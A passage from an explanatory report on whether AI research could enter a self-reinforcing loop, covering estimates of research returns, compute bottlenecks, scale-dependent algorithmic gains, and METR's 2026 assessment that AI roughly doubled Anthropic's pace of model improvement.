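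Their conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. If AI raised productivity by only 1.4x to 2x, the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the gain would be 2% to 4% a point, and the loop would be roughly 4 to 7 times too weak. But if *r* is 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for language models, the required gain falls to about 8% a point, just below the 9%. An average over 16 points also hides any recent rise in the gain. If productivity had gone from 2x to 4x over the last four points, the current gain would be 19% a point.

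Cunningham and colleagues also explain how an acceleration could start and then fade. If two parts of training a model use equal amounts of compute and AI can improve only one of them, total compute can fall by at most half. Some improvements also have a low limit. For example, chip code that already runs at 50% of its maximum speed can only get twice as fast. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making models cheaper to run, and less with new architectures.

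Two of the nine economists, Cunningham and Whitfill, played down the calculation in a July note for METR (2026), after an earlier version of the paper came out. They called the calibration very loose and a first draft. They considered several reasons an acceleration might not last but did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them, and they could not rule out a long and rapid one.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* is more optimistic, estimating from evidence about diminishing returns that a software feedback loop is more likely than not to accelerate after full automation. It argues that if software alone is not enough, AI could still cause acceleration by also improving chip technology and chip production.

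### Naam on parallel agents

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, is more sceptical. In a September 2026 essay on Noahpinion, Noah Smith's economics blog, he estimated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' formula gives a similar shortfall with the survey figures of 1.4x to 2x, but not with the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects it to do so autonomously at some point, but he doubts that this would lead to runaway progress without a major conceptual breakthrough.

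His evidence comes partly from inside OpenAI. On the company's own research tasks, its models succeeded 80% of the time without help only on tasks of up to about 15 minutes, far shorter than coding benchmarks suggest. In his October essay, Naam adds that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If that relationship held, doubling the tokens would increase the number of experiments by about 7%. Tokens are a crude measure of research input, however, since researchers also use AI for work other than experiments, and the supply of chips limits how many experiments they can run.

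Naam's October essay is mainly about how much additional AI agents contribute when they run in parallel. He cites a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, who assume that doubling effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. He contrasts this with experiments in which larger teams of agents solve many problems faster, but their ability to solve harder problems rises logarithmically or more slowly, so each tenfold increase in agents adds only a fixed or shrinking gain.

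In the research equation, logarithmic returns would rule out a lasting acceleration. If the number of agents is proportional to efficiency *A*, research input becomes log *A* and the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to (log *A*)^λ × *A*^(−β). For any positive β, this growth rate eventually falls.

The experiments may not measure the right thing. A team of agents working together on one hard problem differs from a laboratory that tests thousands of separate ideas, where extra researchers can help by covering more ground. Estimates of *r* from past research already include the duplicated work of fast-growing human teams, so Naam's evidence would lower them only if AI agents duplicate each other's work more than people do. *Lossy self-improvement* predicts something like this, with more loss and repetition as companies add agents and computing power. The AI Futures Project's modellers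 think AI systems might instead coordinate better than people.

Naam says the experiments are imperfect and that he may be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Smith says he is agnostic. He thinks Naam's case rests on many assumptions and doubts the dispute matters much in practice, because AI is improving so quickly.

### Large gains without a runaway loop

An *r* below 1 would rule out a runaway loop, but not a large burst of progress. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a calculation from the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, with *r* set to 0.7 and no growth in computing power. Full automation of AI research still produces 3.5 years of progress in its first year. This estimate depends on the assumption that automated researchers start out much faster than human ones.

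An *r* above 1 may also imply less acceleration than the simple equation suggests. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth towards infinite efficiency at a finite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply, because the time each feedback cycle takes would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. If training runs and experiments set a minimum cycle time, progress could still be faster than exponential without efficiency becoming infinite at any finite date.

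## Whether better algorithms require more computing power

Most estimates of the returns to research count only labour, but a shortage of computing power could also limit progress. Researchers must test their ideas in experiments, so a laboratory with millions of AI researchers might still spend most of its time waiting for chips. Some methods also save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so progress might depend on training runs getting bigger. Cunningham and colleagues list experiment compute and training compute as separate possible bottlenecks.

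### Replacing experiments with research labour

Economists describe the trade-off between labour *L* and experiment compute *E* with the constant-elasticity formula that several takeoff models use. With equal weights on the two, research input is

$$R = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

The elasticity of substitution σ measures how readily one input replaces the other. Suppose research labour and computing power both start at 1, and a company multiplies its labour by 10 without buying chips. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the bracket is the average of 1 and 0.1, which is 0.55. Research input rises to 1/0.55, or about 1.8. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and the bracket is the average of 1 and 3.16, which is 2.08. Research input rises to the square of that, or about 4.3, and the gap between the two cases widens as labour grows further.

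| Elasticity σ | Labour up 10x | Labour up 1,000x | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 0.83 | 2.8x | 10x | 32x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 32x | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3x | 270x | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) is below 1, the two are complements, and a fixed stock of chips limits how fast algorithms can improve, however much labour is added. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports economists' estimates for other parts of the economy, which imply a σ between about 0.45 and 0.87. At those values, the maximum speed-up ranges from about 2x to 100x.

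### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI companies. They assumed that a company picks the cheapest mix of staff and research compute, so if labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, the company should raise its compute per employee by σ%. They collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

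Their baseline uses raw compute as the input and estimates an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) of 2.58, which implies that labour can easily replace compute. Their alternative instead uses the number of experiments close in size to the company's leading model, and estimates σ at −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also increases.

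The two versions reach different results because they measure the price of compute differently. One uses the price of chips, which became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade. Companies moved their spending towards chips, as they would if chips could replace people. The other uses the price of a single near-frontier experiment, which rose relative to wages because leading training runs grew so quickly. If companies spend a rising share of their budget on something that is getting more expensive, they probably can't do without it.

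Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company and year, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The baseline estimate is also sensitive to the method and the period. Calculating the price of compute differently lowers it to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 that separates complements from substitutes, and the data from 2020 onwards give 1.5 with a standard error of about 0.7.

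The value of σ changes the condition for a software intelligence explosion:

- If σ is above 1, the condition is the familiar one, that *r* exceeds 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's share of research input must exceed 1.
- If σ is below 1, progress on fixed chips accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as efficiency rises. In that case human researchers alone could also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

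Even in the middle case, the need for compute cuts the effective returns about threefold. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put compute's share at about two thirds, which leaves a third for labour. Their estimate of the returns for language models would fall from 1.89 to about 0.6.

### Getting more from the same chips

Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note, thinks σ is higher in AI research than elsewhere, most likely between 0.83 and 1. The economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that a company staffed entirely by people as good as its best employee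 would progress six times as fast as one staffed by median employees. Better researchers choose better experiments and stop failing ones early, so they learn more from each chip-hour.

Davidson also argues that progress is limited by the number of experiments rather than the number of chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, the leading model grows with the same efficiency gains, so the number of experiments near its size doesn't change. Davidson replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips for ten years, which has reduced the number of possible near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

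That reply is weaker if much of the measured progress came from larger training runs, as the evidence on scale suggests. It also assumes that researchers can learn what they need from small tests. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of GPT-4.5, saying that many changes look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Training on human feedback and training models to reason would probably have done little for a model the size of GPT-2. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, calls the transfer of improvements from small models to large ones a key crux in the debate.

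Davidson gave a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute would rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. As the table shows, an elasticity of 0.83 gives nearly the same result as an elasticity of 1 when labour has grown only 10-fold. He therefore expects any compute bottleneck to matter mainly in the later stages of an intelligence explosion.

### Methods that pay off in larger runs

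Most of the evidence on scale comes from one set of experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for language models between 2012 and 2023. They began with ablations, removing one improvement at a time from a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same error.

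The individual gains were modest:

| Improvement | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| Moving the normalisation step, which keeps numbers inside the network in a stable range, to an earlier point in each layer | 1.87x |
| A newer optimiser, the rule that adjusts the parameters | 1.67x |
| A newer way of encoding the position of each word | 1.44x |
| A newer activation function, the non-linear step inside each layer | 1.17x |
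| A simpler version of the normalisation step | 1.09x |
| Different schedules for the size of the adjustments | Under 1.05x |

The savings also overlapped. The individual savings from four changes made since 2017 multiply to 3.55x, but together the changes saved only 1.33x. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that removing parts one at a time exaggerates what each contributed, just as a Model T engine would perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. All the tested changes together, including replacing the older long short-term memory network (LSTM, a type of recurrent network) with the Transformer, saved 7.9x.

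They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. Error above an irreducible minimum falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The Transformer's curve is steeper, so its advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a high error threshold and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The fitted curves imply that the advantage roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

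An earlier version of the paper, which Epoch AI discussed in February 2026, put the advantage at 6.3x for runs of 10^15 operations and 26x for runs of 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 operations and including the other improvements, it estimated a total gain of over 20,000x, or 2.23x a year. The current version extrapolates only to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, its estimate of the typical notable run in 2023, and finds a total gain of 3,360x, or about 2.1x a year. That gain combines two factors that depend on scale, 352x from replacing the LSTM and 3.7x from the corrected balance between model size and text, with 2.6x from everything else.

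### How well the extrapolation holds

The experiments used runs of up to roughly 10^17 operations, so the 2023 figure is extrapolated about five orders of magnitude beyond the data, and small errors in the exponents can change it a lot. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way, keeping the measured error at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. The annual rate over the 11 years varied much less, from 1.8x to 2.6x.

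At 2017 compute levels, the fitted curves imply a 77x advantage for the Transformer, compared with 60x in the study by Ho and colleagues and 20x to 50x in a 2025 study by Sanderson and colleagues. The extrapolation is therefore a little high but about the right size over its first few orders of magnitude. These comparisons don't test the extrapolation from 2017 to 2023 compute levels. The gap might also shrink if LSTMs were tuned more carefully, since developers spent years learning to scale Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs.

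The paper errs in the other direction by counting the gain from mixture-of-experts designs as a fixed 2x. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, cites two later studies in which this gain also grows with scale. One estimated it at 7x for runs of 10^22 operations and the other at 20x for runs of 10^20. Using 7x instead of 2x would raise the 3,360x total to nearly 12,000x and close most of the remaining gap to 22,000x.

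The yearly rate also depends on the starting date. A gain of a little over 20,000x works out to 2.2x a year if spread over 2012 to 2025, but about 3.5x a year if counted from 2017, when the Transformer appeared. The choice of baseline matters even more. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers shows algorithmic gains of 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but a constant 2x gain, with no yearly growth, compared with ordinary Transformers.

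Most of the measured gain therefore seems to come from a few methods applied at growing scale, although the exact size of the gain is uncertain. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up, supports this with a rate of about 1.6x a year at fixed data and model size. The result covers only text prediction, and Gundlach and colleagues did not test better data or post-training. Epoch AI thinks better data probably explains why capabilities kept rising over the preceding year without much growth in training compute.

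### What slower growth in computing power would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. This rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start, as they acknowledge. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The time horizon rises as a power of effective compute. With their estimated exponent of 0.454, ten times the effective compute gives a horizon 2.8 times as long.
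2. Algorithmic efficiency grows *r* times as fast as experiment compute.
3. If experiment and training compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate also halves the growth of efficiency, and so halves the growth of the time horizon.

They applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute keeps growing at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI that completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone would be delayed by seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

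Adding research staff to the equation changes little. With staff still growing 1.6x a year, halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The first step is less certain. Whitfill and colleagues checked it on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share a recipe but differ in size. A straight line on logarithmic axes fits them well, but the trend flattens at the top. When they allowed for that flattening, the projected delay in reaching one-week tasks grew from two years to seven.

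Time horizons measured before the projected slowdown starts around 2028 can't confirm or refute the delays, but they can test the premise that horizons and compute grow in step at constant rates. The paper used a doubling time of seven months, whereas METR's later data show a doubling every 131 days since 2023, about 1.6 times as fast. If the premise holds, growth in OpenAI's total research compute must have sped up by the same proportion. Otherwise something besides compute, such as reinforcement learning, has been adding to the trend.

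If labour can replace experiments, a slowdown in chips need not slow algorithmic progress while people do the research, because efficiency growth depends on staff growth. Once AI systems do the research, the slowdown matters because they also run on chips. If *r* is below 1, the growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to that of computing power, so halving the growth of computing power halves algorithmic progress even with perfect substitution. Algorithmic progress could avoid this slowdown only if *r* were above 1.

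If experiment compute stops growing, researchers can still run a fixed supply of experiments each year, so progress fades gradually, but the gains from running old methods at larger scale end as soon as training runs stop growing. The 63% annual gain measured against LSTMs would drop to about 28% if compute grew at half its usual rate, and to zero if compute stayed flat, leaving new methods as the only source of progress. Using the paper's earlier version, Forethought calculates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 with compute growing as it did, but would have risen only 155-fold if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations. The halving time would then be about 13 months instead of 7, and nearly all of the remaining progress would come from the one-off switch to the Transformer.

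As long as compute keeps growing, forecasts come out the same whether they treat algorithmic gains as discoveries or as returns to scale. They differ when compute is fixed, as in a software intelligence explosion. If the gains depend on scale, an explosion is less likely, though Epoch AI notes that AI researchers might still find methods that work very well at existing scale, or improve training data enough to avoid the problem. Forethought points out that scale dependence could also raise the estimated chance of an explosion. If each level of compute makes new methods worth using, an explosion that began with training runs of 10^32 operations might have many methods available that were not worth using at 10^27, and past rates of progress would be a poor guide to how many.

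The same uncertainty affects proposals to limit AI development. One international agreement under proposal would cap training runs at 10^24 operations and also restrict algorithmic research, because the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. Forethought argues that if most of that fall depends on larger runs, the cap would stay effective for longer than its proposers expect and the case for restricting research would be weaker. It would also be hard to hold back algorithms while training runs kept growing. At today's scale even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin, so researchers with enough compute would need little skill to find methods like the Transformer.

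## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

A shortage of computing power would slow progress most once AI systems do much of the research. The best evidence on how much they do today comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data in the autumn of 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had been a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. The estimate is very uncertain, and Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public version of the report. Staff surveys, counts of code and tests of AI agents working alone provide weaker evidence, some of which suggests a much smaller effect.

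### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes 11 weeks of work, from 12 August to 29 October. The evaluators interviewed about 15 employees and saw several kinds of internal data:

- benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, with sample tasks
- the history of algorithmic efficiency and model strength in both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and of gains in inference efficiency, data efficiency and the use of chips
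- training compute, headcount and records of which staff had contributed to which advances
- staff surveys, counts of code and spending on running AI agents
- internal documents on research that AI had done on its own, and forecasts for a future model.

Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on records and interviews.

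The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall judgement also draws on non-public evidence. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. They had reason to expect a smaller speedup, because with diminishing returns a marked acceleration would normally require much faster growth in some input.

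The result depends on whether the newest models are included. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic published an estimate of 1.7x with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer internal models. These models also make a lasting change in the trend more plausible than a single jump, although someone looking only at released models could still see one unusually large jump.

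### How much the estimate depends on the analysis

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the uncertainty from which models are chosen and how the index is built, both of which can change the answer.

| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9x (1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Anthropic's estimate without the newest internal models | 1.7x |
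| Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4x |
| Toby Ord's allowance for one large training run | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x (1.3x to 3x plausible) |

Task difficulty matters because this kind of index places models and tasks on the same scale, and the scale's spacing is partly an assumption. If an analyst puts the hardest tasks further apart, a model that newly solves them appears to have improved more. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the data alone cannot rule out a figure near 1.1x.

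The estimate that includes other companies, reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), raises a different doubt. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, which is easier than making progress at the frontier. METR also suggests that Anthropic's models may have been less closely tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' models, which would make the comparison misleading.

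Ord, a philosopher who has written about the limits of scaling, offers another explanation. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and large runs tend to bring one-off jumps. Without that jump, the remaining trend is only about 1.4 times as fast. In the podcast transcript *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better AI systems), Rodriguez reports two replies. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, points out that the benchmark trend is not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. Karthik Tadepalli, whose model puts research returns close to the threshold for an intelligence explosion, expected public data to cast doubt on the result but was convinced after checking.

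An earlier analysis of published scores, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, found almost the same number. It used data up to Mythos Preview and placed the change in trend at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, after which growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 index points a year, or 1.86x. Its data end with the jump that Ord wants to discount, so it is weak support. The later internal models are better evidence because their scores stayed on the steeper trend, which a one-off jump would not explain.

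METR says it could be overestimating the acceleration because the index favours tasks with checkable answers, because it gives too little weight to causes other than AI, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be underestimating the acceleration because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, because automating more research tasks could speed up progress further, and because the index has sometimes missed gains in real-world impact. For example, Rodriguez notes that improvement in AI's mathematics scores hasn't sped up much, even though AI systems have begun to solve famous open problems.

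### Whether AI caused the acceleration

METR is confident that training compute did not cause the change, because Anthropic's training compute kept growing but no faster than before. The main remaining candidates are hiring, better data, research breakthroughs and AI assistance.

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. If that is right, progress without AI would now run at about 1.2x the old rate, instead of 1.9x. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had other causes, but it thought AI was a key reason the faster trend had continued.

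There is little published evidence for the 80%. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the largest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. Rodriguez adds that the acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help, but the timing alone doesn't show whether AI assistance or something else that changed that autumn was responsible. A single hiring spree or discovery would be a better explanation for a temporary rise than for one that lasted a year.

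Faster benchmark growth can also have causes unrelated to automated research. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four capability measures had sped up since 2023, apparently because of the shift to reasoning models. That shift began before October 2025, so it is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's later change.

METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This is relevant to the dispute about experiment compute, because a severe shortage should already have limited the gain from extra research labour. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and METR's view of them changed several times during the assessment, so METR has little confidence in this finding.

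### From individual uplift to faster progress

Uplift is the factor by which AI raises the output of a researcher or a laboratory. A large uplift on one activity can become a small gain in overall progress, because each later stage of research has other inputs that AI hasn't changed. For example, suppose that a researcher spends 40% of the working week writing code and that AI makes this part ten times as fast:

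1. The week's work now takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 weeks, so the researcher's productivity rises by a factor of 1/0.64, or 1.56.
2. Research input also includes experiment compute. If labour and compute have equal weights and the compute doesn't change, research input rises by the square root of 1.56, which is 1.25.
3. Algorithmic efficiency then grows 1.25 times as fast at first. Starting from 3x a year, or 1.10 log points, it speeds up to 1.37 log points, or about 3.9x a year.
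4. Overall progress also depends on growth in physical computing power. If that continues at 3.75x a year, or 1.32 log points, total growth in effective compute rises from 2.42 to 2.69 log points a year, a gain of 11%.

If coding is two fifths of a researcher's work and AI makes it ten times as fast, overall progress becomes only about 1.1 times as fast. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the researcher would be 1.67 times as productive, and overall progress would be about 1.13 times as fast.

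Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the overall pace, arguing that if AI has doubled it, AI must have sped up researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra now works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. With the growth rates in the example, the required uplift is as follows.

| Overall pace | Speed-up needed in algorithmic progress | Uplift needed in research labour |
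|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 1.2x | 1.5x |
| 1.4x | 1.9x | 3.5x |
| 1.9x | 3.0x | 9x |
| 3x | 5.4x | 29x |

If AI is responsible for only 80% of the acceleration, it raises the overall pace to about 1.7x, which requires an uplift of about 7x. Under Cotra's own rounded assumptions, doubling the pace requires an uplift of 4x to 9x.

She then raises this to perhaps 10x, because a one-off uplift has less effect as the easier ideas run out. Suppose that research labour jumps enough to double the overall pace of progress, and research input afterwards grows only as fast as it did before. If researchers don't duplicate each other's work, the research equation implies that progress slows to about 1.4 times the old pace after six months and 1.2 times after a year. Keeping the pace doubled for a year therefore requires an uplift that keeps growing.

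The equal weighting of labour and compute matters a great deal. Ho and Whitfill put labour's share of research input at about one third. At that weight, doubling the overall pace would take roughly a 33-fold uplift, which is more than even Anthropic's staff claim. If METR's estimate is right, either labour counts for more than a third, or AI also helps researchers learn more from each chip-hour, as Tom Davidson expects better researchers to do. If the true figure is 1.4x, a more ordinary uplift would be enough to explain it.

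Cotra's 10x also requires each researcher to work as if they had ten days for every calendar day. This is stricter than having ten times as many staff, who would duplicate some of each other's work.

### Staff surveys and counts of code

Anthropic's staff report productivity gains of the size that Cotra's calculation requires. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October 2026, up from about 6 times with Mythos 5 a few months earlier and 4 times in the spring. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her 10x. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because staff answered with little effort, by clicking an emoji, and because their answers describe their own work rather than the company's progress.

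Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract of METR's 2025 randomised trial, in which 16 experienced programmers estimated afterwards that AI tools had cut their working time by 20%, when the tools had increased it by 19%. The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so we can infer little about current productivity from the slowdown. But the programmers' error is still a reason to distrust surveys that rely on self-reports.

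In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked respondents one question about speed and three about the value of what they produced with AI tools around March 2026. Speed and value can differ because people may use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. Someone who finishes twice as many tasks produces only 50% more value if the additional tasks are worth half as much. METR considers surveys cheap and useful for questions that could not otherwise be studied, but warns that people struggle to answer complex numerical questions accurately.

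That problem had already affected Anthropic's safety assessments. In a May review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and said the argument overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

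Code output can be counted, so it doesn't depend on opinion. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what this implies for researchers' total output. He found an uplift above 2x from coding agents alone under every economic model he tried. Not all of his colleagues at METR agree.

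The estimated speedup depends on the assumptions. In a simple model where a researcher's output is a weighted product of code and other work, 8 times as much code doubles output if code has a weight of one third (8^(1/3) = 2), but multiplies it by only 1.5 if the weight is one fifth. Kwa also assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025. If each line were half as useful, the effective increase in code would be fourfold, and output would rise to 1.6 times its previous level at a weight of one third. Line counts also don't measure whether the additional code led to better models.

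These sources suggest that the uplift from AI is real but poorly measured. In the spring of 2026, Todd judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive but probably not enough to speed up progress much. At about that time, Greenblatt estimated a labour uplift of 1.6x, which would raise overall progress by only about 12% in the worked example. Either uplift has risen several-fold since then, or benchmark growth overstates what AI has contributed.

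### Tests of AI systems working on their own

Most of the speed-up at Anthropic comes from AI assisting people. METR heard of early signs that fully autonomous AI work would soon contribute more, and several other measurements are meant to track that change.

Anthropic's automation index estimates the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the index doesn't measure how fast the research goes. If Claude removed 26% of the human workload, the staff could do about 1.35 times as much (1/0.74), which is far below the uplift Cotra calculates. The rest would have to come from Claude's help with the 74% that people still lead. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Mowshowitz, reports that Todd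 has extrapolated the index to Claude leading most of the research by mid-2027 and to near-full automation by the end of that year. Six months of data is little to base such a forecast on, and the last tasks may be the hardest to hand over.

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours had doubled, from 23% in March to 46% in October. The resulting speedup depends on how long a person needs to check the AI's work. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, checking an AI's attempt takes half an hour, and a failed attempt is useless. At a 23% success rate, trying the AI first takes 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.8 hours on average, which makes the researcher only 7% faster. At 46%, it takes 2.1 hours, and the researcher is 1.4 times as fast. Steady improvement in skill could therefore produce a sudden change in research speed once models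 pass a certain reliability. The success rate doesn't show how much of a laboratory's work consists of tasks like these, and OpenAI's researchers still choose the tasks.

Open-ended research is harder for AI systems. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports two "shadow evaluations", in which AI agents worked on the questions of unpublished research papers and the original authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Two cases can't establish a success rate, and the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which is older than the models Anthropic now uses internally. The test also gives little evidence of how much faster a human researcher would be with such an agent. It does suggest that the agents could handle the engineering but fell short on research taste, which is the decisive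 factor in the AI Futures Model once coding is automated.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration, so its documents record how the company's view changed over 2026. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. The baseline includes the fastest extended progress the company achieved without significant help from AI. Automated research must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration.

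This comparison is stricter than the one behind METR's 1.9x figure, which uses a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025 that may have been unusually slow. The figure would be lower if measured against Anthropic's best earlier period. Cotra still interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already passed the threshold.

Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two in its public risk report in August, but the private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97x. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15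 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not.

On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described the model as far below the company's human researchers and its effect on research as in line with current trends. Later that month, the company's document for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5x or more. Because the trend itself is getting steeper, the assessment of Mythos 5.1 offers little reassurance.

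On 10 November, in a filing for its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. Zinner notes that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputes that assessment. Anthropic's two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the whole company. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them, so its filing does not independently confirm METR's number.

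The filing also explains why the company might act on a forecast. Benchmark scores reflect research that has already happened, so a company that waits for them to show a doubling will notice it late. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier version of the filing that it had failed to identify such an acceleration until after it happened.

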